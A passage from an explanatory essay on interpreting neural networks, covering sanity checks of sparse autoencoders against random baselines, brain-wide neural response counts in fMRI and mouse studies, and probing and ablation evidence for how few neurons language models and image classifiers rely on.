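A latent can also respond because its feature really is more common in one class than in the other. Suppose that computer code makes up 12% of the tokens in one class and 10% in the other, and that a latent for closing brackets fires on 1% of code tokens and nowhere else. It then fires on 0.12% of tokens in the first class and 0.10% in the second. With about 210,000 independent tokens per class, nearly the same number as for the river latent, that difference becomes barely statistically significant. Every other latent for code would respond in the same way, whatever the contrast was meant to isolate.

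The threshold does not filter out the bracket latent's response, because the SAE correctly detects more code in one class. The size of a response doesn't identify its cause either, since interference and a small imbalance in the texts can change a firing rate by the same amount. Balancing the two classes for code would remove the bracket latent's response but leave the river latent's.

Some features are so closely correlated that an SAE may not separate them. Full stops and line breaks tend to occur together, and Sun and colleagues found that latents that track the distance from one also tended to track the distance from the other. They suggest that these latents may combine two features. If so, comparing different positions within a sentence would also show changes in latents that seem to be about paragraphs.

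The opposite problem is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one feature among several latents. Layer 25 has 114 latents that promote or suppress tokens sharing an initial character. Some cover a whole letter, such as B, while others cover a longer beginning, such as "br". Several latents could therefore respond differently to texts that arguably differ in only one property, whether the next word starts with B. Because the number of responding latents depends partly on how finely the SAE divides features, we can't treat it as the number of properties that differ.

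### Would random latents respond too?

So far, we have assumed that each latent stands for a feature, or a mixture of features, that the model learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first built artificial activity with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

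They then trained SAEs on real activity from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. One had a random decoder, so each latent added a random direction to the reconstruction. Another had a random encoder, so a random weighted sum determined when each latent fired. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The results below are for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 latents.

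| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The accuracy column measures how well one latent, chosen for its difference in mean activity, identifies properties such as sentiment or a person's profession. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing others.

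To measure interpretability, one language model wrote a description of each latent, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate that latent. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. With a random encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have cosines of about 0.02, so the decoder can learn a great deal within the limit, and the encoder has no such limit. The fully random components are a harsher test, and the trained SAE clearly outperformed them in variance explained and causal editing. Across all the models and layers with repeated runs, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance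 in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at identifying properties in 21 and at causal editing in 20.

Identifying a property is the task closest to counting responding latents, and the gap between trained and partly random SAEs on this task was small at layer 12. The best latent with a random encoder reached 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a property by chance. When they gave a probe the best five latents to test whether trained latents do better as a group, the best partly random SAE was still only 3–8% behind.

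Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs in the usual way but randomised the language model. Using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained SAEs on the finished model, the model before any training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word repeated. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and then used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens activated those latents.

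In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that similar scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because its input already has structure. Each word has its own vector and most words are rare, so the input is a sparse code, and multiplying it by random weights changes the directions without destroying the sparsity. One latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, running shoes and medical simulators. This latent is easy to describe, but it responds to the word regardless of its meaning.

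Neither team counted how many latents respond to a contrast, but their results suggest that the count could be high without learned features in the SAE, or even in the network. In an SAE with a random encoder, each score is the activity's position along a random direction, and random directions respond to a contrast as often as neurons do when the contrast's axis is randomly oriented. In an untrained network, the "trainers" latent would respond to any contrast in which that word appeared more often in one class. A researcher who finds that 60% of latents respond to truth would need to compare that figure with the percentages for an SAE with a random encoder and similar firing rates and for an SAE trained on an untrained network.

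Defenders of SAEs mostly accept these findings but dispute what follows from them. According to a forum discussion of the work on random transformers, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks considered the results valid but partly a consequence of how the automatic scoring works. Other research supports their suspicion of the scores. Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that scores based on written descriptions mix up the quality of the description with the interpretability of the latent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined a standard set of SAE tests and found two unfit for use and the others noisier than researchers had assumed. A test that can barely distinguish a good SAE from a bad one will also make a random SAE look competitive.

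This defence also weakens the case that trained latents are meaningful, because much of the evidence for it came from the same kinds of test. It doesn't refute the critics' main conclusion either. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how SAEs are evaluated, not SAEs themselves, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

When Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens, they found a difference that the scores had not captured. In random networks, latents tended to fire on one word or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, the only place they found latents that fired on many different words and still matched their descriptions. A truth contrast that moved latents of this kind in the trained network, but only single-word latents in the random one,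 would be better evidence of something learned than any difference between the two counts.

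## What do widespread responses in the brain turn out to reflect?

Neuroscientists have counted responding brain regions and neurons for decades, and their counts range from almost none to almost all. In some experiments, they measured several contrasts in the same brains and checked what else differed between the two sides of each contrast, which helps explain this range.

### Nearly the whole brain can follow a simple task

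Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which depend on the activity of nearby neurons. According to an article in Discover, a typical study scans about 20 people, each of whom repeats a task a few dozen times. The maps usually show a few active regions. Gonzalez-Castillo, Saad and colleagues (2012) instead scanned three people as each repeated one task 500 times. The task combined a simple visual stimulus with a test of attention. Over 95% of the brain showed signal changes that followed the timing of the task. Thyreau and colleagues got a similar result by scanning 1,326 people.

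Gonzalez-Castillo's team blamed the sparse maps of earlier studies partly on noise. Averaging over 500 repetitions instead of 30 shrinks the noise to about a quarter, which makes much weaker responses statistically significant.

The team also blamed overly strict models of what a response looks like. A standard analysis might look for a signal that rises when the task starts and stays up until the task stops. Over four measurements with the task on and four with it off, the expected pattern is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. A region that responds briefly whenever the task starts or stops would produce 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The correlation between the two patterns is zero, even though the region follows the task perfectly.

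When the team grouped regions by the shape of their response, the groups made anatomical sense, were symmetrical across the two halves of the brain and looked similar in different people. A single disturbance of the whole head, such as a change in breathing, would be unlikely to produce such groups. But doing a task differs from resting in many ways, including alertness and effort, and the 95% figure doesn't show which of these differences each region responds to.

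In the original 3-tesla scans, each measured block of tissue, or voxel, was about 53 cubic millimetres, large enough to mix grey matter, which contains most of the neurons' cell bodies, with other tissue. Gonzalez-Castillo, Handwerker and colleagues, in *Activation extent and tissue specificity of high-TSNR BOLD at 7T*, therefore used a 7-tesla scanner, which locates signals more precisely. In the full results, about 86% of grey matter responded to the most demanding task, and less responded to easier ones. Different people did the easy and hard tasks, so individual differences may explain part of this gap. The shape of the response again varied by region. The most common shape was a sustained fall in the signal, which counts as a response just as a rise does.

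Other tasks also produce widespread responses. Schilling, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks*, brushed people's palms, asked them to tap their fingers and showed them a flashing checkerboard. Each task alternated between 30 seconds on and 30 seconds off, so they looked for a rhythm of one cycle per minute that was stronger than in resting scans. They found it in nearly every region for every task, even in white matter, which is mostly connecting fibres. They say the signal could come from neurons or from some coupling between blood vessels in different regions.

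The strongest responses were still in the expected places, such as the visual areas for the checkerboard and the motor areas for finger tapping. The size of the responses is therefore a much better guide to which task a person was doing than the share of regions that responded.

### One mouse task, several counts

A voxel of 53 cubic millimetres contains roughly a million neurons and could respond when only a small fraction of them do. Electrodes can show how many neurons respond. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings by the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration in which 12 laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task. The electrodes picked up 621,733 "units", which here means sources of electrical spikes that software has separated. Some units are clusters of several neurons. The main analysis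 used 62,857 well-isolated neurons in 201 brain regions.

On each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a delay. In blocks of 20 to 100 trials, the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time, so when it was faint or absent, a mouse could also use recent trials to guess the correct side.

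These rules make the variables correlated. Suppose a mouse is correct on 80% of trials, and one of its neurons fires 10 times per second before a left turn and 5 times before a right turn, wherever the patch is. When the patch is on the left, the neuron averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 spikes per second. When the patch is on the right, it averages 6. The neuron seems to respond to the patch only because the patch predicts the turn. If a researcher compares only trials with the same turn, the difference disappears, because both averages are 10 for left turns and 5 for right turns.

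Angelaki and colleagues used both kinds of comparison. They trained a decoder, much like a linear probe, to predict each variable from a region's activity without holding the others constant. They also tested single neurons on trials that differed in one variable but matched on the others. Finally, they measured the distance between a region's average activity in the two conditions, and tested that distance by shuffling labels only among matched trials. The table gives the number of significant regions out of 201.

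| Contrast | Decoder, nothing held constant | Single neurons, matched trials | Population distance, matched trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on left or right | 40 | 19 | 104 |
| Turn to left or right | 172 | 120 | 115 |
| Reward or error | 198 | 193 | 200 |

In the matched single-neuron test, 0.5% of all neurons tracked the side of the patch and 4% tracked the choice of turn. Half of the 40 regions that had seemed to respond to the patch dropped out, but this may be partly because the single-neuron test is less sensitive. To vary the patch while keeping the turn constant, it has to compare correct trials with errors, and an average session of 645 trials contains only about 120 errors. It also can't add up weak signals across neurons. When measured by the population distance, which pools each region's neurons across all the mice, 104 regions responded to the patch even with matched trials.

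The 0.5% could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the patch appeared in only two places, so the test would miss visual neurons that respond to other parts of the screen. Even in the visual cortex, no more than about 10% of neurons tracked the side of the patch. It could be too high because a neuron qualified if it passed an unmatched test at p < 0.001 and a matched one at p < 0.05. A neuron that responds only to the turn could easily pass the first test, and would pass the second 5% of the time by chance. If 4% of neurons respond to the turn, this could raise the share that seem to track the patch by as much as 0.2 percentage points.

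Matching is less effective for reward. The side of the patch and the direction of the turn together determine whether the mouse gets water, so no comparison can vary the reward while keeping both constant. Rewarded mice also lick, and during rewards, activity in many regions oscillated about ten times per second in step with the licking. This rhythm was missing after errors. Angelaki and colleagues conclude that movement probably outweighs any more abstract response to reward. Sound contributes too, since auditory regions responded to the noise burst and to the click of the water valve. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with rewards that involve no movement, or comparing the same licking movements when the mouse is thirsty and when it is not.

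The response to reward was nearly universal but small. Reward explained more of the neurons' activity than any other event in the task, but on average it accounted for less than 1% of a neuron's variance. In most regions, more than half of the neurons also correlated with movements of the nose, paws, pupils or tongue. The same recordings therefore contain a variable that 0.5% of neurons track and others that affect most of the brain.

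The widespread response to choice is harder to attribute to general alertness, which should affect left and right turns equally because they take similar effort and can earn the same reward. The response also cannot reflect the sensation of turning the wheel, because the analysis used only activity from before the wheel moved. A response can therefore be widespread and still reflect the variable the researcher set out to study.

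### Borrowing another mouse's movements

Matching trials doesn't by itself remove the slow drift that linked mouse neurons to the price of Bitcoin in Meijer's study. The brain-wide map collaboration therefore built null models that preserve how each variable is structured over time. It generated new sequences for the patch using the task's own random rule. To simulate new choices and rewards, it used a model of the mouse's behaviour fitted to each session.

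Nobody had a good enough model of how mice turn a wheel, so for wheel movements the team used recordings from other sessions, including those of other mice, which it called "imposter sessions". The decoder had to predict the mouse's own movements better than it could predict the movements from an imposter session.

This is a demanding test, because mice speed up and slow down in similar ways once they start to turn the wheel. Activity in one mouse can partly predict another mouse's wheel speed, so a decoder beats the null only if it detects something about the particular movement. Before correction for this null, decoders predicted speed much better than velocity, which also includes direction. But speed follows a more stereotyped course, so imposters' speeds were easier to predict too. After the correction, decoding was significant in 163 regions for speed and 164 for velocity.

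### Neurons that respond to combinations

Some neurons respond to several variables even when researchers carefully separate those variables. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits Rigotti and colleagues (2013) with the term "mixed selectivity" for this property, which they described in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Mixed selectivity matters most when it is non-linear, meaning that a neuron's response to a combination of variables is not the sum of its responses to each one.

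Suppose an animal must press a lever if a light or a tone is on, but not if both are. Neuron 1 responds to the light, neuron 2 to the tone, neuron 3 to the sum of the two, and neuron 4 only when both are on.

| Light | Tone | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 2 × neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
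| Off | On | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On | On | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear readout of neurons 1 and 2 can't solve this task. Whatever weights it uses, its totals for the two middle rows add up to the same number as its totals for the first and last rows. The middle totals therefore can't both be above a threshold while the others are both below it. Neuron 3 doesn't help, because it only repeats the sum of neurons 1 and 2. Neuron 4 does help, as the last column shows. There are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four situations. A linear readout can produce 14 of them without neuron 4 and all 16 with it.

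Rigotti and colleagues studied monkeys performing a memory task. As *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains, they showed that non-linear mixing gives a population's activity more dimensions, and the number of groupings a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes also represent information more reliably, even if no later neuron needs a linear readout.

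Neuron 4 averages 0.5 when the light is on and 0 when it is off, and likewise for the tone. It therefore counts as responding to both contrasts, and a population of such neurons could respond to almost every contrast in a task. Other neurons could still read out the light alone. According to *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, mixed selectivity lets a population represent several variables with little interference when other neurons read out one of them.

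*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports prefrontal recordings from monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. Some neurons responded only to the numbers, only to their order or only to the decision, while others responded to mixtures of these. The population still represented the decision in a small subspace that did not depend on the numbers, and a readout of "same" or "different" worked for new pairs. The researcher in the truth study makes a similar claim, and the mixed neurons are not evidence against it.

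But a high count of mixed neurons doesn't show that a network has learned a useful code. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a type of network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. In these networks, 99.9% of 1,000 units responded significantly to a combination of two task variables. The count also depends on how "mixed" is defined. In a trained network, *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found that 21.6% of units responded to both the current rule and the sensory stimulus. It also classed units that responded to both red and green as mixed, although these are two values of one variable.

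### Neurons that respond to almost nothing

Researchers recording from epilepsy patients have found neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain involved in memory, that respond to pictures of only one of the people shown. The best known is the "Jennifer Aniston neuron". These neurons may be concept cells, which would each respond to a single concept and so form a local code. But an experiment typically shows pictures of only about 100 people and things, so a neuron that responds to one of them might also respond to many others that the patient wasn't shown.

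Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, estimated the true response rates from the number of neurons that responded to no pictures, one, two and so on. A model in which all neurons respond to the same share of pictures fitted very badly. A model with two groups fitted the hippocampus data well, with 7% of neurons responding to 2.6% of pictures each and the other 93% to only about 0.1%. This model fitted less well in neighbouring areas.

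At these response rates, the neurons that respond in an experiment are a strongly biased sample. Suppose an experiment shows 100 pictures while recording 1,000 hippocampal neurons. Of the 70 neurons in the more responsive group, about 65 respond at least once. Of the other 930, only about 88 do, so nearly 850 neurons don't respond to any picture. The more responsive group makes up 7% of the neurons but 42% of those that respond, so a study that describes only the responding neurons makes the hippocampus look less selective than it is. Even neurons in the sparser group may not be concept cells in the strict sense. If a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, a neuron with a response rate of 0.1% would respond to ten of them.

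The estimate also depends on what counts as a response. Magyar and Collins count only responses above a threshold set by the experimenters. Other researchers have used a measure based on the full range of firing rates and found values of 30–40%. Magyar and Collins argue that this measure may mostly reflect variation in low background firing. With enough trials, a significance test would also detect that variation. A neuron's firing could therefore differ significantly between almost any two sets of pictures even if the neuron fires strongly for only a few pictures.

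Testing too few pictures can also hide a neuron's selectivity. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey cortex, and 205 in V4, a later one. They used artificial networks trained to predict each neuron's responses to screen 1.2 million images. A language model then described what the most activating images had in common. New images made from these descriptions drove 96.1% of V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. The networks predicted these responses, so the test still needs repeating in monkeys. A clear description of a neuron's favourite images also explains little about its weaker responses to everything else.

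### Where the comparison with artificial networks fails

The percentages from mice can't be compared directly with the 90% in the truth study. With about 320 trials on each side of a contrast (half of an average session), a neuron needs an observed d of roughly 0.26 to reach p < 0.001. A researcher studying a language model can detect smaller effects by adding statements, but a mouse can complete only a limited number of trials.

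Researchers also record only some of a brain's neurons. Of the 621,733 units in the mouse recordings, 75,708 passed the quality checks, and the recordings cannot detect a neuron that never fires. In a language model, researchers can read all 4,096 neurons in a layer, including the silent ones. This largely removes the sampling bias found in studies of concept cells, but not the bias from testing too narrow a range of inputs.

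A language model has no blood vessels and doesn't lick, although surprise or the format of a prompt might take the place of movement.

Energy use and wiring also give reasons to expect broader responses in artificial networks than in brains. Spikes use energy, and Magyar and Collins cite calculations that the most energy-efficient neurons would respond to only a few percent of stimuli. A standard language model does about the same amount of computation whether an activation is zero or not, so keeping neurons inactive brings no comparable saving. A brain region receives direct input from only some of the others, so a signal about choice in 120 regions must have spread widely or arisen in several places. The neurons in a transformer layer all take input from the same residual stream, so a single signal can reach all of them at once.

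## Are a few of the responding units special, and does the network rely on them?

Suppose the activations of three neurons in a layer all rise by the same amount when a statement is true, but the rest of the network uses only the second neuron. Any one of the three would be enough to distinguish true statements from false ones, and you couldn't tell from their activity which one the network uses.

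Counting the significant units shows how many respond to a property. To find out how few are enough to read the property, a researcher has to restrict a probe to a handful of units. To find out how many the network uses, the researcher has to disable units and observe the effect on the output.

### Reading a property from a few neurons

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) tested how few neurons a probe needs in four language models, including BERT. They trained linear probes to label words and ranked the neurons by the size of the weights the probes gave them. They then retrained the probes on the top-ranked neurons, adding 1% of the neurons at a time until accuracy came within half a percentage point of the full probe's. In BERT, 400 of the 9,984 neurons (4%) were enough to identify parts of speech. Labeling a word's role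 in the structure of its sentence took 1,500 neurons (15%) in BERT and 33% of the neurons in one of the other models.

To check the ranking, the team kept 20% of the neurons and set the rest to zero. For parts of speech in BERT, the probe's accuracy was 90% with the top neurons, 28% with random ones and 17% with the bottom ones. For the structural labels, it was 75%, 71% and 59%. The team took this as a sign that many neurons carry the same information about syntax.

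The large gap for parts of speech is harder to interpret. The team did not retrain the probe for this check, and a probe that has learned to use every neuron may fail when 80% of them are silenced, even if the other 20% contain all the information. The team had also tuned the penalty on the probe's weights partly to widen the accuracy gap between the top and bottom neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues developed the approach further in 2023 as sparse probing, in which a probe may use at most k neurons. Trying every combination takes too long for all but the smallest k, so they first kept the neurons with the largest differences in average activity. They then fitted a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated until k remained. They did this for more than 100 features in seven models, with k from 256 down to 1.

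A single neuron was enough to detect some features, such as whether text was in French, while others took a few neurons. Three neurons in one layer each responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words in the test. Larger models needed fewer neurons on average, though not for every feature.

A neuron can be an excellent detector in a probe's data set and still respond to other things. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly, but in a larger sample, titles accounted for less than half of its activity and section headings accounted for the rest. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a sparse probe can leave out important neurons because they duplicate ones it already uses. So even when k is the smallest number of neurons a probe needs, many more may contain the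 same information.

### Ten neurons for grammaticality

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared small sets of selected neurons with random sets of the same size. They mainly wanted to find out whether language models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by something other than how probable the sentences are. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, so it may be more probable than a correct sentence with an unusual meaning.

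Researchers damaged copies of 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, using activity at the last token, and tested it on benchmarks with more natural errors, such as "The cats licked itself." On the largest English benchmark, the probes for six models had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 when sentence probability was used as the score.

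Several results suggest that the probe detects something close to grammaticality. Its scores correlated only weakly with probability on this benchmark (0.23 to 0.31). It was worse than probability at separating plausible from implausible sentences when both were grammatical, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A probe trained only on English also usually beat probability in the six other languages tested.

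To find out how few neurons a probe needs, the team joined the residual-stream activity of all layers into one vector of roughly 33,000 to 150,000 coordinates, depending on the model. They penalised the probe's weights until only a chosen share, from 0.5% down to 0.01%, were nonzero. The smallest share is around 4 coordinates in the smallest model and 16 in the largest. They then trained a new probe on only the coordinates with nonzero weights, and trained others on 30 random sets of the same size.

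A probe worked with only ten selected coordinates. Random sets also did well, but the selected sets did better, and their advantage grew as the sets shrank. Wang and colleagues conclude that most layers contain information about grammaticality, but that a small subset of neurons holds a disproportionate share of it and the property can "potentially be localized to a handful of neurons". The selected coordinates came from many layers but were concentrated in the last.

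### Why random neurons do nearly as well

A layer with no special neurons can produce the same pattern. One example is a layer with the randomly oriented truth axis that could explain the 90% in the invented study. The axis has a D of 3, and activity varies so much along it that a typical neuron has a d of about 0.70. Each neuron's activity combines the statement's position along the axis with its own noise, which we can assume is independent. The table gives the accuracy of the best linear probe on different numbers of neurons.

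| Neurons in the probe | Chosen at random | Chosen for the largest entries in the axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 84% |
| 10 | 81% | 92% |
| 100 | 92% | 93% |
| All 4,096 | 93% | 93% |

The probe uses the neurons to estimate one number, the statement's position along the axis. A hundred random neurons estimate it so well that adding the other 3,996 hardly helps. The remaining errors come from true and false statements whose positions overlap, which adding neurons can't correct. Ten random neurons give a noisy estimate, so choosing neurons that follow the axis closely helps. Selection therefore helps more as the set shrinks, as it did for grammaticality.

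Random sets do well because of this redundancy. If all the noise were independent and D were still 3, ten random neurons would reach only 53% and the ten best 60%. Joining the layers, as Wang and colleagues did, probably adds redundancy, because a coordinate of the residual stream often has similar values in neighbouring layers.

The ten best neurons in the table are the tail of a bell curve. None has a dedicated role, but a probe on all ten predicts truth almost as well as a probe on the whole layer. A successful probe on ten selected neurons is therefore weak evidence that a network has neurons dedicated to grammaticality. Outperforming ten random neurons doesn't add much evidence, because the ten best of any large group will do that. A stricter test would compare them with the ten best of a set of random mixtures of neurons, with as many mixtures as the layer has neurons.

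### How localisers choose their units

Many researchers select responding units for further study. They call the contrast they use to select the units a localiser, after the scans that neuroscientists use to find, for example, the language areas of a particular person's brain. Researchers use different rules to decide which units to keep.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) present TopoLM, a small language model whose units have positions on a 28 × 28 grid in each layer. Its training rewards nearby units for responding alike, as nearby neurons in the brain tend to. The team compared the units' responses to 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words, and defined the model's "core language system" as all the units that remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

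AlKhamissi and colleagues instead keep a fixed share of units, the 1% with the strongest response. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* adopts their 1% cutoff and repeats its main analyses with 0.5% and 5%.

Neither rule measures how localised a property is. If a researcher keeps every significant unit, the size of the set depends on the number of sentences. Rathi and colleagues also averaged each unit's activity with that of its neighbours before testing, to imitate the coarse resolution of a brain scan, so a unit with no preference of its own could become significant because of the units around it. If the researcher keeps the top 1%, a model with 131,072 units will always have a "language network" of 1,310 units, whether ten units respond or all of them do. Repeating the analysis with 0.5% and 5% shows whether the conclusions depend on the cut-off, but it can't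 show whether there is a natural boundary or where it lies.

Disabling the selected units (ablation) is more informative. *On Emergent Social World Models* ablates units that a localiser had linked to reasoning about other people's beliefs in 20 language models, then tests the models on understanding what a speaker implies. It concludes that the two abilities share causally relevant units to a non-trivial degree. Its control is an equivalent ablation of the least active units. Jamaa and colleagues add random units as a second control. The random control matters because setting a unit to zero has little effect if it was already close to zero, so ablating even an arbitrary set of active units might do more damage than ablating the least active ones.

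*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises a related objection to the work of AlKhamissi and colleagues. Setting units to zero can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, which may harm performance regardless of what the units do. The localiser may also have picked out a few outlier neurons with extreme values, and removing those could damage almost any ability. Damage also does not show that the localiser found all the relevant units, since removing only some of them can be enough to cause it.

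### Do selective units matter more than others?

One would expect the most selective units to be the most important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three image classifiers. They gave each unit a class selectivity index:

index = (activity for its favourite class − average for the others) / (activity for its favourite class + average for the others)

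A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 if a unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

They then set individual units to zero and measured the increase in the network's error. In a network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity index and the increase in error from removing it was only 0.095. In one that classified small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although almost all of that correlation came from the early layers. Two of the researchers summarised the result in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), writing that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with confusing activity.

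The study compared strong responses with weak ones, which isn't the same as comparing units that respond with units that don't. With enough images, even a unit with an index of 0.01 would count as significant.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) asked why probes work so well on selective units if removing those units has so little effect. They divided the units in each layer of four image classifiers into 16 equal-sized groups by their selectivity for a class and their overall activity. They trained a probe on each group to recognise the class, then separately set the group's activations to zero and measured how many places the correct answer fell in the network's ranking.

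Probes did best on groups of units that responded much more to the class than to other classes, and on groups that responded much less. Removing the groups that responded less had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class. This may be because units were removed by setting their activity to zero. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 for pictures of a junco, a small bird, and 2 for other pictures. A probe can use the 0 as evidence of a junco, but setting the unit to zero for a junco picture changes nothing, because its activity is already 0.

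Removing the group of units that were both most selective and most active did the most damage in all four networks. The effect varied a lot with the class. In AlexNet, removing this group from one layer lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places for bookcases, while no removal lowered it by more than 60 for juncos. Activity may matter partly because setting a very active unit to zero is a bigger change than setting a less active one to zero. But high activity alone did not make units important in AlexNet and one other network, where few groups mattered besides the most selective and active one.

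The result also depends on how units are removed and how damage is measured. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activity with its average did more damage than setting it to zero, so which method is harsher may depend on the network. According to *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a follow-up by Zhou and colleagues found that removing class-selective units made networks worse at particular classes but often left overall accuracy unchanged because other classes improved.

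### How backups can hide a unit's role

Removing one unit can also have no effect because another does the same job. Suppose neurons A and B are both 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and the network answers "true" if either is active. Removing either one alone doesn't change its answers, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that the network uses neither, even though removing both would leave it unable to recognise true statements.

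A backup neuron may not respond to the contrast. Suppose neuron A is at 1 for true statements, as before, and neuron B receives a truth signal of 1 from an earlier layer and subtracts A's activity from it. B is then at 1 − 1 = 0 for true statements and also at 0 for false ones, so a count of responding units would not include it. If the researcher disables A, B rises to 1 for true statements and takes over A's role.

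Some training methods encourage networks to duplicate information across units. Dropout, for example, switches off a random share of units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network could withstand this by copying information to just enough units. In their tests, networks trained with dropout to memorise randomly assigned labels lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share dropped in training, after which accuracy fell quickly.

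The French neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied may be another example. In a model with 70 million parameters, setting one to zero raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8% on average and had almost no effect on other text. Doing the same in a model with 6.9 billion parameters raised the error on French text by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 40 times as many neurons, so other neurons may do some of the same work, or each may do a smaller part of it.

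Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem of backups by changing how much selectivity a network learned in the first place. During training, they added a term to the quantity that the network minimises:

training loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

The term penalises selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. Because the term covers every unit outside the output layer, the network cannot keep its selectivity by moving it from one of these units to another.

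Cutting average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not reduce the accuracy of ResNet20, an image classifier. The selectivity index fell from 0.22, where a unit is 56% more active for its top class than for the rest, to about 0.09, where it is 19% more active. Cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. In ResNet18, a moderate reduction in selectivity raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% when the reward was strong enough.

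Selectivity might have moved from single units to directions that combine many units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the direction with the highest class selectivity. This maximum generally fell as the penalty increased, so the penalty did more than shift selectivity away from single units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same, so some directions near the output remained selective despite the penalty on individual units. The researcher in the truth study proposes roughly this arrangement, although classes in an image classifier are very different from truth in a language model.

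These experiments show that image classifiers don't need highly selective units, but not whether a network trained without such a penalty relies on the selective units it has.

### Evidence for small causal sets

More recent work on language models has found small sets of neurons with large and specific effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct form of the verb, and estimated each neuron's contribution to this preference:

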